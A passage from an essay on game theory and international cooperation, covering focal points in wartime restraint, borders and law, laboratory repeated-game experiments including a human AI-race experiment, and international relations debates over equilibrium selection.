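Schelling's historical example is poison gas. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and by the end of the First World War gas had killed roughly 90,000 people and injured more than a million. In the Second World War, all the major powers had stocks of gas and expected their enemies to use it. Britain gave gas masks to its whole population. Yet the armies in Europe almost never used gas in battle.

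Schelling's statement that gas was not used in World War II is too broad, since Japan used it in China and Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with it in its extermination camps. His explanation concerns armies that could retaliate with gas. They might have agreed on many limits, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, only from shells and aircraft, or only after a warning. Some of these might have suited both sides, but each would have raised questions about what counted as a violation, and the enemies had little chance to discuss the answers. Both sides could understand "no gas" without discussion, and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, had already drawn attention to that limit.

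One competing explanation is deterrence. Churchill announced in May 1942 that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt promised in June 1943 to retaliate for any use by the Axis. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers feared the Allies had them too. A second explanation is that gas was not very useful. Its effect depends on the weather, troops can protect themselves against it, and lingering kinds contaminate ground an attacker wants to cross. When Churchill asked his military advisers in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected retaliation.

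Earlier wars help separate these explanations. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. The line between gas and no gas was just as clear there as in France in 1940, so clarity alone did not produce restraint. Gas also cannot have been useless everywhere, since Italy and Japan both chose to use it. Their opponents were poorly protected and could not retaliate in kind, which fits deterrence and usefulness better than a clear line as an explanation.

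Deterrence and Schelling's explanation are compatible, however. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can support many limits, including "no gas" and "gas only at the front". Deterrence gave the armies a reason to keep to some limit, and Schelling explains why that limit was no gas at all. The explanation that does compete with his is that gas was militarily useless. If neither side would have gained from using gas even without retaliation, withholding it was each side's best reply, and there was no choice among equilibria to explain.

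The limit on bombing civilians, unlike the one on gas, collapsed. At the start of the war, Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from Roosevelt not to bomb civilians, but this limit was blurred because it depended on how accurate the bombers were and what counted as a military target. In August 1940, German aircraft dropped bombs on central London, apparently by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London deliberately. Schelling would predict that a blurred limit would collapse while a sharp one survived. But the same thing would be expected if air forces believed that bombing cities could win the war and armies did not believe that about gas, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

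### Old lines on new maps

Borders offer many more cases, and old maps record which lines were available beforehand. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders that secession, partition and force produced in the twentieth century. They found that states mostly drew these borders along earlier administrative frontiers, rather than around national groups or along defensible terrain. Borders that followed such frontiers led to fewer territorial disputes later, and the disputes that did arise were much less likely to become military confrontations.

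For example, when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the boundaries between its republics became international borders, although Soviet officials had drawn them for internal purposes and often with little regard to where people lived. African governments had agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had at independence. Many disliked particular borders, but if one government redrew its own, no other border would have been safe.

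However, the connection with peace may have another cause. Neighbors that already get on badly are more likely to fight over territory and end up with a border wherever the fighting stops. Their later disputes could come from the old hostility rather than the lack of a precedent. Old frontiers also affect payoffs. People on each side have built roads, tax offices and courts around them, so moving the line is expensive. Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier solves a long-term coordination problem as well as a short-term bargaining problem. To the extent that it does so by making the line easier to maintain, an analyst could in principle include the effect in the payoff table.

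Old borders can also cause disputes when several of them compete. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* (Abramson and Carter 2016) compares European boundaries between the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and the French Revolution in 1789 with the territorial claims that states made after the Congress of Vienna in 1815. It finds that claims tended to arise in places with competing historical borders. A government that wants more land can cite whichever past border favors it, and its neighbor can cite a different one. For example, the 1991 border placed Crimea in Ukraine, but Russia justified annexing it in 2014 partly by appealing to the
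period before 1954, when it belonged to the Russian republic.

In its appendix, *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* tests whether the effect arises because regions with many old borders have always been violent. It finds that militarised disputes do not account for the effect. The result also holds if the measure leaves out the borders of states that still existed after 1815.

### Law as a signal

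Even when nobody enforces international law, it can make one outcome stand out. Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel examined territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 in their 2011 article *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* They assessed the legal merits of each side's claim and found that states were more likely to settle peacefully when the relevant law was clear and favored one side. When both sides had a respectable legal case, the law did not point to a single outcome they could agree on.

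A clear legal advantage might also work by convincing the weaker claimant that it was in the wrong, or by making its leaders worry about their reputation abroad. These effects are easier to separate in a laboratory than in diplomatic records. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler held sanctions and the law's legitimacy constant and had people act out a property dispute. A legal rule changed their behavior only when the situation included an element of coordination. If the rule had worked by moral authority alone, it should also have changed behavior when that element was absent.

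James Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* (2014) treats the laws of war as a way of choosing among the equilibria of a repeated game. Two armies could treat prisoners well or badly, and either practice could last if each army expected it from the other. A treaty states in advance which practice to expect and which acts would justify a response. Ratification shows each government that the other has accepted the same standard.

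Morrow tested this with data on twentieth-century wars between states, covering conduct such as the treatment of prisoners and civilians, the use of gas, and bombing. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's compliance followed the other's more closely. Compliance was generally better on chemical weapons, which governments control centrally, than on civilians, whom individual soldiers can mistreat without orders. That difference fits the folk theorem for noisy signals described earlier, since a government that learns of a murdered prisoner may not know whether its enemy ordered the killing.

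A focal point can help only when both sides prefer some limit to none. Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers in the Second World War, and some 3.3 million of them, or about 58 per cent, died, compared with about 4 per cent of its British and American prisoners. The Soviet Union's failure to ratify the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, which the other three states had ratified, cannot explain most of this difference. In July 1941, the Soviet government offered to observe the older Hague rules if Germany did the same, and Germany ignored the offer. Germany intended to destroy the Soviet state and regarded much of its population as expendable, so the payoffs on the Eastern Front were different.

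### Making an outcome stand out

Sometimes many agreements would benefit everyone and none is obvious. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast studied such a case in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions* (1993), which explains how the European Community built its internal market. They start from the folk theorem. The member states could all gain from freer trade, but they could have organised it in many ways, each with different winners. Garrett and Weingast argue that common interests were therefore not enough to explain the arrangement that emerged, and that an institution had to construct a focal point.

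In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled on a German regulation that kept out cassis, a French blackcurrant liqueur, because it contained less alcohol than German law required of fruit liqueurs. The court held that Germany needed a good reason, such as a danger to health, to exclude a drink lawfully sold in France. The European Commission turned the ruling into a general principle called mutual recognition, under which each state normally admits goods that meet another member's standards. The alternative, negotiating common standards product by product, had been very slow. Mutual recognition became central to the program for completing the internal market by the end of 1992.

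Garrett and Weingast argue that the court also helped sustain the arrangement. No treaty could list every regulation that might restrict trade, so governments would often have disagreed in good faith about whether one of them had cheated. The court's rulings on such cases gave all the members the same view of what counted as a violation. Without that shared view, retaliation that the injured state saw as punishment would have looked to the other state like a fresh offence.

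Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier disputed part of this story in a 1994 article on the ruling. They found that the decision mattered because the Commission used it boldly, which provoked opposition and then political bargaining. The decision did not by itself produce agreement on mutual recognition. The principle also suited governments that already wanted to liberalise trade. As with the UNRRA formula, the interests of powerful states helped determine which idea became focal. Still, those governments could have liberalised trade by other routes, and the ruling gave them one that was ready to use.

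### Can any outcome be called focal afterwards?

The main objection to focal points is that one can always find something special about an outcome after it has happened. Schelling's discussion of the Korean War is open to this objection. He says the 38th parallel was a powerful focus for a stalemate, the narrow "waist" of the peninsula was a strong alternative, and a river conspicuously marked the northern border. The war ended near the parallel, but his account could also have explained an end at the waist or the river. A theory that can explain every stopping place has the same weakness as Rasmusen's repeated games, in which every record of behavior fits some equilibrium.

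The best reply is to measure what stands out without using the outcome to be explained. *Focal points in pure coordination games* (1994), a companion study by Mehta and colleagues, does this by testing hypotheses about which labels people would use, such as that they would pair each circle on a page with the nearest square. The results generally confirmed these hypotheses. Schelling's tax problem is another kind of test, because he changed only the description and people's answers changed.

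Researchers can also ask one group what stands out and then observe a different group. In *Harnessing the Power of Focal Points To Measure Social Agreement*, participants rated the tone of newspaper articles and news broadcasts and had an incentive to match other people's ratings, so their answers measured what they thought others perceived. In 2013, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber used the same method to predict behavior, paying people to match the most common rating of how appropriate various ways of dividing $10 were. In one version, a player started with all $10 and could give some away, while in another, each player started with $5 and one could take from the other. The possible final divisions were the same, but people rated them differently, and their ratings helped predict how a separate group would divide the money in each version.

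For borders, old maps serve the same purpose as the first group. They show which frontiers had been drawn before the new state existed, and nobody can add one afterwards to fit the result. This makes the evidence on borders stronger than the example of gas. The evidence on law falls in between, because researchers who assess legal claims can use texts that existed before a settlement but usually know how the dispute ended.

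An independent measure can still mislead if it surveys the wrong people. Schelling's New Haven respondents might have failed to choose the same meeting place as someone from Tokyo, and a survey of students is weak evidence of what a general or a foreign minister finds obvious. To name a focal limit for AI in advance, a forecaster would have to ask officials in both countries which limit they expect the other side to expect. Different answers from the two groups would be a reason to doubt that either limit would hold without further negotiation.

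## What do people do in repeated games in the laboratory?

Experiments on repeated games usually remove most of what could make an outcome focal. The players are anonymous, sit at computers, and often choose between neutrally labeled actions. They can rely on little except the payoffs, the chance of another round, and their own experience, so these experiments are a good test of whether payoffs and patience are enough to predict which equilibrium people reach.

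### An endless game that fits into an hour

Experiments cannot go on forever, so in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced a substitute for infinite repetition. After each round, the same two players play again with a fixed probability that everybody knows. This probability acts as the discount factor, and the players never know which round will be the last. When the probability is 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

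When Roth and Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9, cooperation in the first round rose only from 19 to 36 per cent. But their subjects faced a programmed opponent and played only one game at each probability, and only the best performer won a prize.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected these problems. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas against each other for money, with a new partner for each game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game continued. After the first three games at each setting, the students cooperated 9 per cent of the time when the game always ended after one round, 27 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.5, and 37 per cent when it was 0.75.

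People might cooperate more in longer games even if they know when the game will end, so Dal Bó ran the other sessions with fixed lengths of one, two and four rounds, which match the average lengths of the games with dice. In the last round of the four-round games, 11 per cent cooperated, compared with 35 per cent in the fourth round of the games with a 0.75 chance of continuing. The players were therefore responding to the possibility of future rounds, as the theory predicts.

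Dal Bó also compared two payoff tables in games with a 0.5 chance of continuing after each round. Permanent cooperation was an equilibrium under only one of the tables. Both players cooperated in 19 per cent of rounds under that table and in 3 per cent under the other. The theory correctly predicted which table would produce more cooperation, but even 19 per cent is far below the constant cooperation that would have been best for both players.

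### How sure a player has to be

A player deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what happens if the other player does not. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, compare grim trigger with always racing:

- If B always races, A loses 1 by playing grim trigger. It gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round, and after that both plans give it 1 per round.
- If B plays grim trigger, the totals worked out earlier make grim trigger better for A than racing by *G* = (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).

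Suppose A thinks that B plays grim trigger with probability *p*, and otherwise always races. Grim trigger is the better plan on average if *pG* is larger than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be above

1/(1 + *G*) = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor | Gain from trusting a cooperator (*G*) | Loss from trusting a racer | Probability of cooperation that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
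| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | about 0.06 |

At the equilibrium threshold of 0.5, A would have to be certain that B would cooperate. If the choice is between grim trigger and always racing, cooperation is risk dominant only above 0.6. The results are the same with tit-for-tat in place of grim trigger, because both respond the same way to a player who always races.

The equilibrium threshold does not account for how much a state loses by holding back while the other races. Suppose a state that holds back alone gets −15 instead of 0. Permanent restraint is still an equilibrium at discount factors of 0.5 and above, because neither state holds back alone in that equilibrium. But the loss from holding back against a state that races rises from 1 to 16, so at a discount factor of 0.75, A needs to be 80 per cent sure that B will hold back, instead of 20 per cent, before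 holding back itself.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested how well this measure predicts cooperation. They recruited 266 students at New York University and had each play between 23 and 77 repeated games, so they had plenty of time to learn. Defecting against a cooperator paid 50 points, cooperating against a defector paid 12, and mutual defection paid 25. The payoff from mutual cooperation and the chance of another round varied between sessions.

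| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Probability of cooperation that a player needs | Players who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | Cooperation never pays | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every row except the top one, but in three of those five rows most players began by defecting. Lack of practice doesn't explain this, because in the two versions of the game where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, first-round cooperation fell from 31 per cent early in the sessions to 22 per cent later. Renegotiation doesn't explain it either, since Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that mutual cooperation passes most versions of the renegotiation test in all five rows.

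Where cooperation was risk dominant, it rose from 47 to 71 per cent, but it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions. Only the version in the bottom row reached high cooperation in every session.

The strategies people seem to have used also don't quite fit the theory. Always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for about 80 per cent of the choices in later games, and grim trigger accounted for few. Tit-for-tat can fail the test of subgame perfection, so people may be cooperating through threats that the test rules out.

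### How much the measure explains

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, surveyed the experiments that followed. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and probabilities of continuing. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players began by cooperating when cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 per cent when it was not. When cooperation was risk dominant, 56 per cent began by cooperating, compared with 16 per cent when it was not.

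Risk dominance is a poor guide to whether a particular pair will cooperate. Cooperation is risk dominant if it is worthwhile for a player who thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, but the exact probability needed is more informative. In two of the pooled experiments, the chance of another round was 0.875 and cooperation was risk dominant. In one, a player needed to think the other about 5 per cent likely to cooperate, and 86 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In the other, the probability needed was 35 per cent, and only about a third cooperated.

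The survey also includes a game equivalent to the one above with a payoff of −15 for holding back alone. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran it in a single session with 20 people and a continuation chance of 0.75. Very few cooperated, although cooperation was an equilibrium. One session this small is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if players worry about being exploited.

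Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs and the chance of another round. Applying their estimates to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives these approximate rates:

| Discount factor | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 75% |

These figures are rough because they come from a simple formula fitted to many different games, but they show how much the effect of patience depends on experience. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 7 percentage points among beginners, compared with 32 among players in their fifteenth game. Inexperience probably explains much of the weakness of Roth and Murnighan's original result, since their subjects had almost no chance to learn.

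### Same payoffs, different histories

Players learn partly from chance events in earlier games. In the pooled data, someone whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating, usually with a different partner. Players were also about 6 points more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5, although its length was decided by chance and does not predict how long the next game will be.

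Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, based a model on this kind of learning. It assumes that a player's first move in a new game depends on how far the discount factor is above or below the risk-dominance threshold, and on the player's payoffs so far from cooperating and defecting. After the first round, players in the model respond only to the previous round. Real players behaved similarly, cooperating 97 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 5 per cent after mutual defection, and about a third of the time when only one player had cooperated in the previous round.

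In one example, cooperation is exactly at the risk-dominance threshold and a new player has a 43 per cent chance of starting a game by cooperating. After a first game with five rounds of mutual cooperation, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If the player instead exploits a cooperator once and then spends four rounds in mutual defection, it falls to 31 per cent. Two people who follow the same rule can therefore become a habitual cooperator and a habitual defector if they meet different partners.

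Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the learning model on 161 sessions with 2,612 participants, each time predicting sessions not used to fit it. A forecast that gave every session the same cooperation rate had a typical error of about 23 percentage points. Using only the distance from the risk-dominance threshold reduced this to 14 points, and the learning model reduced it to 12. More complicated machine-learning methods did no better. The learning model's typical error was 13 points for types of game that were absent from the data used to fit it.

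That is good for a model with six parameters, but it predicts the average of a whole session, which can hide a lot of variation. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated very long sessions and found that results could still differ widely when the discount factor was moderately above the threshold. After 10,000 games, cooperation in the middle 90 per cent of simulated sessions ranged from zero to 79 per cent, even though the payoffs, discount factor and learning rule were the same in every session. In such cases, an observer would need to know what happened in the early games to predict where a group would end up.

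### Groups that depend on their least cooperative member

Group size can matter as much as payoffs. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies a game in which each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7. Everyone's payoff rises with the lowest number picked in the group, but a player who picks a number above the lowest pays a penalty. If all players choose the same number, nobody gains by changing alone, so the game has seven such equilibria, and everyone prefers the one in which all choose 7.

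Groups of 14 to 16 people nevertheless fell to the bottom within a few rounds, while pairs who stayed together usually rose to the top. The stag hunt can illustrate why. A player with one partner needs to be 75 per cent sure that the partner will hold back. Suppose instead that fifteen players must all hold back for any of them to get 4. If they decide independently, each player needs to think every other player about 98 per cent likely to hold back. At 90 per cent each, the chance that the other fourteen all hold back is only 23 per cent.

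Early rounds matter because a low number gives everyone else a reason to choose a lower one in the next round. A member of a large group who tries to reverse the decline earns less unless everyone else follows, while in a pair only one other person has to follow. Crawford (1991) argues in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that uncertainty about what others would do seems to have driven these results, and that the traditional refinements do not explain them. This would be a reason to expect trouble from an AI agreement that fails as soon as one of many developers breaks it, even if they all want it to succeed.

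### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) report an experiment closer to the subject of AI. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Once the players had completed five rounds, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level.

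Unsafe development also paid more in every round. Two Safe players got 1 each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback at the end, which would wipe out everything the player had earned. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

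Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, but the data did not support them. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. If the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. But that estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out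 players' first-round choices. The title overstates what is only suggestive evidence that falling behind makes people take risks.

The rules may also have produced much of this behavior. Setbacks could affect only players who won or tied, so a player who was behind and stayed behind could choose Unsafe without any risk. Getting slightly ahead also carried little risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of at most 10 per cent. This earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and splitting the prize. Small differences in progress may matter less in a real AI race, and an accident could hurt the loser and everyone else as well as the winner.

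### From students to governments

The experiments give reasonably good evidence that cooperation becomes more likely when players expect the game to last longer, gain more from cooperating, or lose less from being exploited. The cooperation rates in these experiments are harder to apply to states.

Patience had its largest effects only after people had practised, and two governments cannot practise by repeating an AI race many times. The results from first games may therefore be the better comparison, and those barely change with the discount factor. But the United States and China have dealt with each other for decades, while the students played against strangers. Nobody knows how far experience of trade disputes or arms talks would count as practice for a contest over AI.

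Governments can also talk before they choose, which most of these students could not do. Maximilian Andres proposes a different threshold for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players communicate first. In his experiments, cooperation matched the predictions of his threshold where they differed from those of the usual ones. An analyst who applies the risk-dominance threshold to two governments in regular contact could therefore be using the wrong one.

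Even a reliable rate of cooperation would be little help in predicting how one pair will behave. If two players each have a 75 per cent chance of starting with cooperation, and they decide independently, both will do so only 56 per cent of the time. Researchers can average over hundreds of pairs in a laboratory, but they have only one contest between the United States and China to observe.

The stakes are hardest to compare. A student at New York University who cooperated with a defector lost 13 points, or about 8 cents, relative to defecting too. A government that showed restraint while its rival did not might lose its military position. The measure can account for this if an analyst can estimate the loss. If the government in the first example, with its discount factor of 0.855, would lose 1 from misplaced trust, it needs to think its rival at least 9 per cent likely to show restraint.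 If it would lose 16, it needs to think this at least 62 per cent likely. Faint signs of goodwill might be enough in the first case, but in the second the government would probably want inspectors, or some way to catch up quickly if its rival cheated.

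## How have international relations scholars dealt with the indeterminacy?

Experimenters can have students play the same game many times, but scholars of international relations have only the few contests that history provides. When repeated games reached the field in the 1980s, most scholars welcomed the variety of possible outcomes. Realists had long argued that states rarely cooperate where their security is at stake, because no world government enforces their promises. Repeated games showed that this conclusion does not follow, since the threat of retaliation can partly replace enforcement by a government.

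Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularised the idea that repeated interaction can sustain cooperation. Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat won, and it won again in a larger tournament whose entrants knew the first result. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that international institutions help states cooperate by making it easier to recognise cheating and to expect future dealings. Kenneth Oye's collection *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986) applied similar reasoning to arms races, trade wars and finance.

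Critics, including Joanne Gowa in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book, replied that showing that cooperation is possible does not show that it is likely. The folk theorem supports this point, because a permanent arms race is also an equilibrium. Axelrod's tournaments do not settle whether cooperation is likely, because tit-for-tat's win depended on which programs people submitted. It would have come last if every other program had always defected.

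Cooperation theory, as this school came to be called, made a prediction that avoids the problem of choosing an equilibrium. As Fearon (1998) summarises it in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, new cooperation should appear when states come to value the future more, can monitor each other better, or find new gains to share. Because this prediction only compares situations, it can be tested against evidence. Laboratory results on longer games broadly support it, but Fearon gives a reason why states might behave differently.

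### Two world orders in one game

In the 1980s and 1990s, realists and neoliberals (the school of Keohane and Oye) argued about what states want. According to Niou and Ordeshook's *Less Filling, Tastes Great* (1994), realists accept that states may care about their absolute welfare in the long run. But they think threats to survival force states to watch their relative position, which makes cooperation harder and institutions less useful. Neoliberals see less reason to assume that states care about relative gains, so they expect more cooperation and a larger role for institutions.

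Niou and Ordeshook argue that both schools have mistaken a result for a cause. Attributing such goals to states, they write, is "a mere redescription of the alternative equilibria". In their example, three countries hold 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. Country 1 might propose to country 2 that they split all of country 3's resources, leaving them with 150 each. If country 2 agrees, country 3 can buy off country 1 with 30 units, or look for a partner and make a counterthreat. The game ends once any country holds half of all resources, because it could then exploit any further conflict to overcome the others.

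In *Realism Versus Neoliberalism*, Niou and Ordeshook compare two equilibria of a game among countries with no world government. In the balance-of-power equilibrium, countries make and answer threats, and nothing guarantees that all of them will survive. In the collective-security equilibrium, every country's sovereignty is safe because the countries refuse to join threats and instead act together against any country that makes one.

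Suppose a trade agreement would make all three countries richer, but country 1 most of all. In the balance-of-power equilibrium, the other two have reason to hesitate, because their safety depends on their share of the total. In the collective-security equilibrium, they can accept the agreement as long as country 1 does not become strong enough to defeat them together. An observer would conclude from the first case that states care about relative gains, and from the second that they care about absolute gains. But the countries want the same things and play the same game in both cases, and only their expectations of one another have changed.

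The dispute between realists and neoliberals over the importance of institutions has a similar explanation. Collective security is not what game theorists call a strong equilibrium, because a group of countries could gain by abandoning it together. Countries 1 and 2, for instance, could agree to divide country 3. Countries may also find that their promise to defend a victim is not worth keeping once an attack occurs. Niou and Ordeshook therefore think institutions are critical to keeping collective security stable but less important to a balance of power. Realists and neoliberals could each be right about the kind of world they have in mind.

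If Niou and Ordeshook are right, a jealous foreign policy may show only which equilibrium the states are in, and is not evidence that human nature or the lack of a world government makes states jealous. Robert Powell offered another explanation, based on payoffs, in a 1991 article. He argued that states worry about relative gains when the losses from fighting are small enough for a partner to turn its gains into a profitable attack. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need a case in which states stopped worrying about relative gains although the losses they expected from fighting had not changed. Such cases are hard to find. France and West Germany became partners after 1945, for example, but American troops and the Soviet threat had changed their payoffs as well as their expectations.

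Niou and Ordeshook propose that scholars study how countries coordinate on an equilibrium, how institutions arise to sustain it, and how a state can signal that it will do its part. They do not explain which equilibrium the countries will reach.

### Disagreement among efficient outcomes

Choosing among equilibria is hard partly because states must settle on one of the good ones as well as avoid the bad ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used above, permanent restraint is efficient, and so is the lopsided regime in which A races alone every fourth round. A prefers the lopsided regime and B prefers restraint, so the two states can agree that mutual racing is wasteful and still disagree about what should replace it.

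Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that this kind of conflict is more common in international politics than the problem of cheating. His subtitle, *Life on the Pareto Frontier*, refers to the set of efficient outcomes. He studied broadcasting, satellite images, telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies, and concluded that power explained the arrangements better than efforts to solve a shared problem. Powerful states could often do without agreement on broadcasting and satellite images, but they needed other states' cooperation over radio frequencies because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other.

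If Krasner is right, then to predict which efficient outcome states will reach, an analyst needs to know which of them would lose less without a deal.

### Why a longer future can delay agreement

Krasner's work encouraged scholars to ask whether a given problem was about choosing an outcome or about preventing cheating. Fearon replies that most problems are about both. States first have to bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then have to enforce it. He notes that the folk theorem turns almost any infinitely repeated game with mixed motives into a bargaining problem, because it gives the players many enforceable outcomes that they rank differently. In his model, choosing among equilibria is a contest between the states themselves:

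1. Two agreements are possible. Each state prefers a different one, but both prefer either agreement to none.
2. Each state decides how long to hold out for its preferred agreement. Until one gives in, both bear the cost of having no agreement.
3. The states then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen agreement, with grim trigger as the punishment. A cheat gains for a while before the other state notices.
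4. If the states expect neither agreement to survive cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously. If only one would survive, they have nothing to bargain about.
5. If both would survive, the state that holds out longer wins the difference between the two agreements in every later year. The more the states value the future, the more this prize is worth today.
6. Waiting also costs less to a state that values the future, because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much to it as one now. Both states therefore hold out longer.

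The table uses Fearon's example, in which each state loses 5 per year without an agreement, and gets 1 per year from its preferred agreement and 0 from the other. The second column adds the assumption that a state that cheats gets 20 per year until the other state notices. A discount rate of 10 per cent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9, and lower rates mean more patient states.

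| Discount rate | Longest detection time at which agreements hold | Average wait for an agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 4.5 years | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 22 years | 10 years | 10% |

When states are more patient, they can enforce an agreement with much poorer monitoring, but they take longer to reach one. Cooperation theorists had recognised only the first effect.

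The table shows waiting times for the equilibria with the longest average wait. Fearon's bargaining phase has many other equilibria, including some in which one state gives in immediately. The result also depends on having only two possible agreements. In standard bargaining models, states that can propose any compromise and know each other's costs agree immediately at any discount rate. If they do not know each other's costs, long delays occur in some equilibria but not in others.

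Fearon also studies a case with two possible agreements, in which only the state itself knows its yearly cost of having no agreement. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a state with a cost of 1.5 holds out for up to four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for up to seventeen. The first concession comes after about three years on average. (Fearon's figure of about ten years is the average time at which the state willing to hold out longer would have given in.) The state with the lower cost gets the agreement it prefers, which supports Krasner's view of power. But if the states know each other's costs, the equilibria with long delays tend to favor the state with the higher cost. Krasner's conclusion therefore depends partly on what the states know about each other.

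### Delay in trade and arms talks

Trade talks fit Fearon's account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to yield on farm subsidies. Studies of negotiations often find that governments argue more about who should concede than about who might cheat.

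Fearon himself points out that this evidence is biased. States that expect cheating to ruin every agreement do not negotiate seriously, so a scholar who studies only negotiations will miss them. To reduce the bias, he looks at the whole history of American and Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and there was little serious bargaining in the 1950s. When bargaining became serious, it concerned things each side could check from outside, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, once satellites could photograph them, missile launchers.

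But monitoring does not explain everything. Matthew Evangelista found that most American officials in the 1950s would have preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically reach, which suggests that the two sides had no shared interest in an agreement. Fearon points instead to a memorandum of June 1955 in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever. Dulles did not want to give up that bargaining power without getting much in return. On this reading, he thought the race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The memorandum is good evidence of Dulles's thinking, but it does not show that Soviet leaders were holding out for the same reason.

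The claim that patience causes delay has much weaker support. Fearon could not measure governments' discount rates, so he compared types of agreement by how long states expect them to last. States expect territorial settlements to be permanent, and disputes over territory often drag on for decades, as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands has. Governments usually agree quickly on short-lived measures such as joint intervention in currency markets. But territory may also matter more to governments, be harder to divide, and arouse more opposition at home, and any of these could explain the difference.

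Fearon's distinction also weakens some of the evidence for realism. Joseph Grieco and Michael Mastanduno had shown that the United States, Europe and Japan bargained hard for relative advantage in trade. But states bargain hard over any prize, so this does not show that they feared each other's growth. Showing that would require evidence that leaders expected a partner to use its larger gains for military threats or economic extortion, and Fearon found little such evidence in these cases.

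### What had the models delivered?

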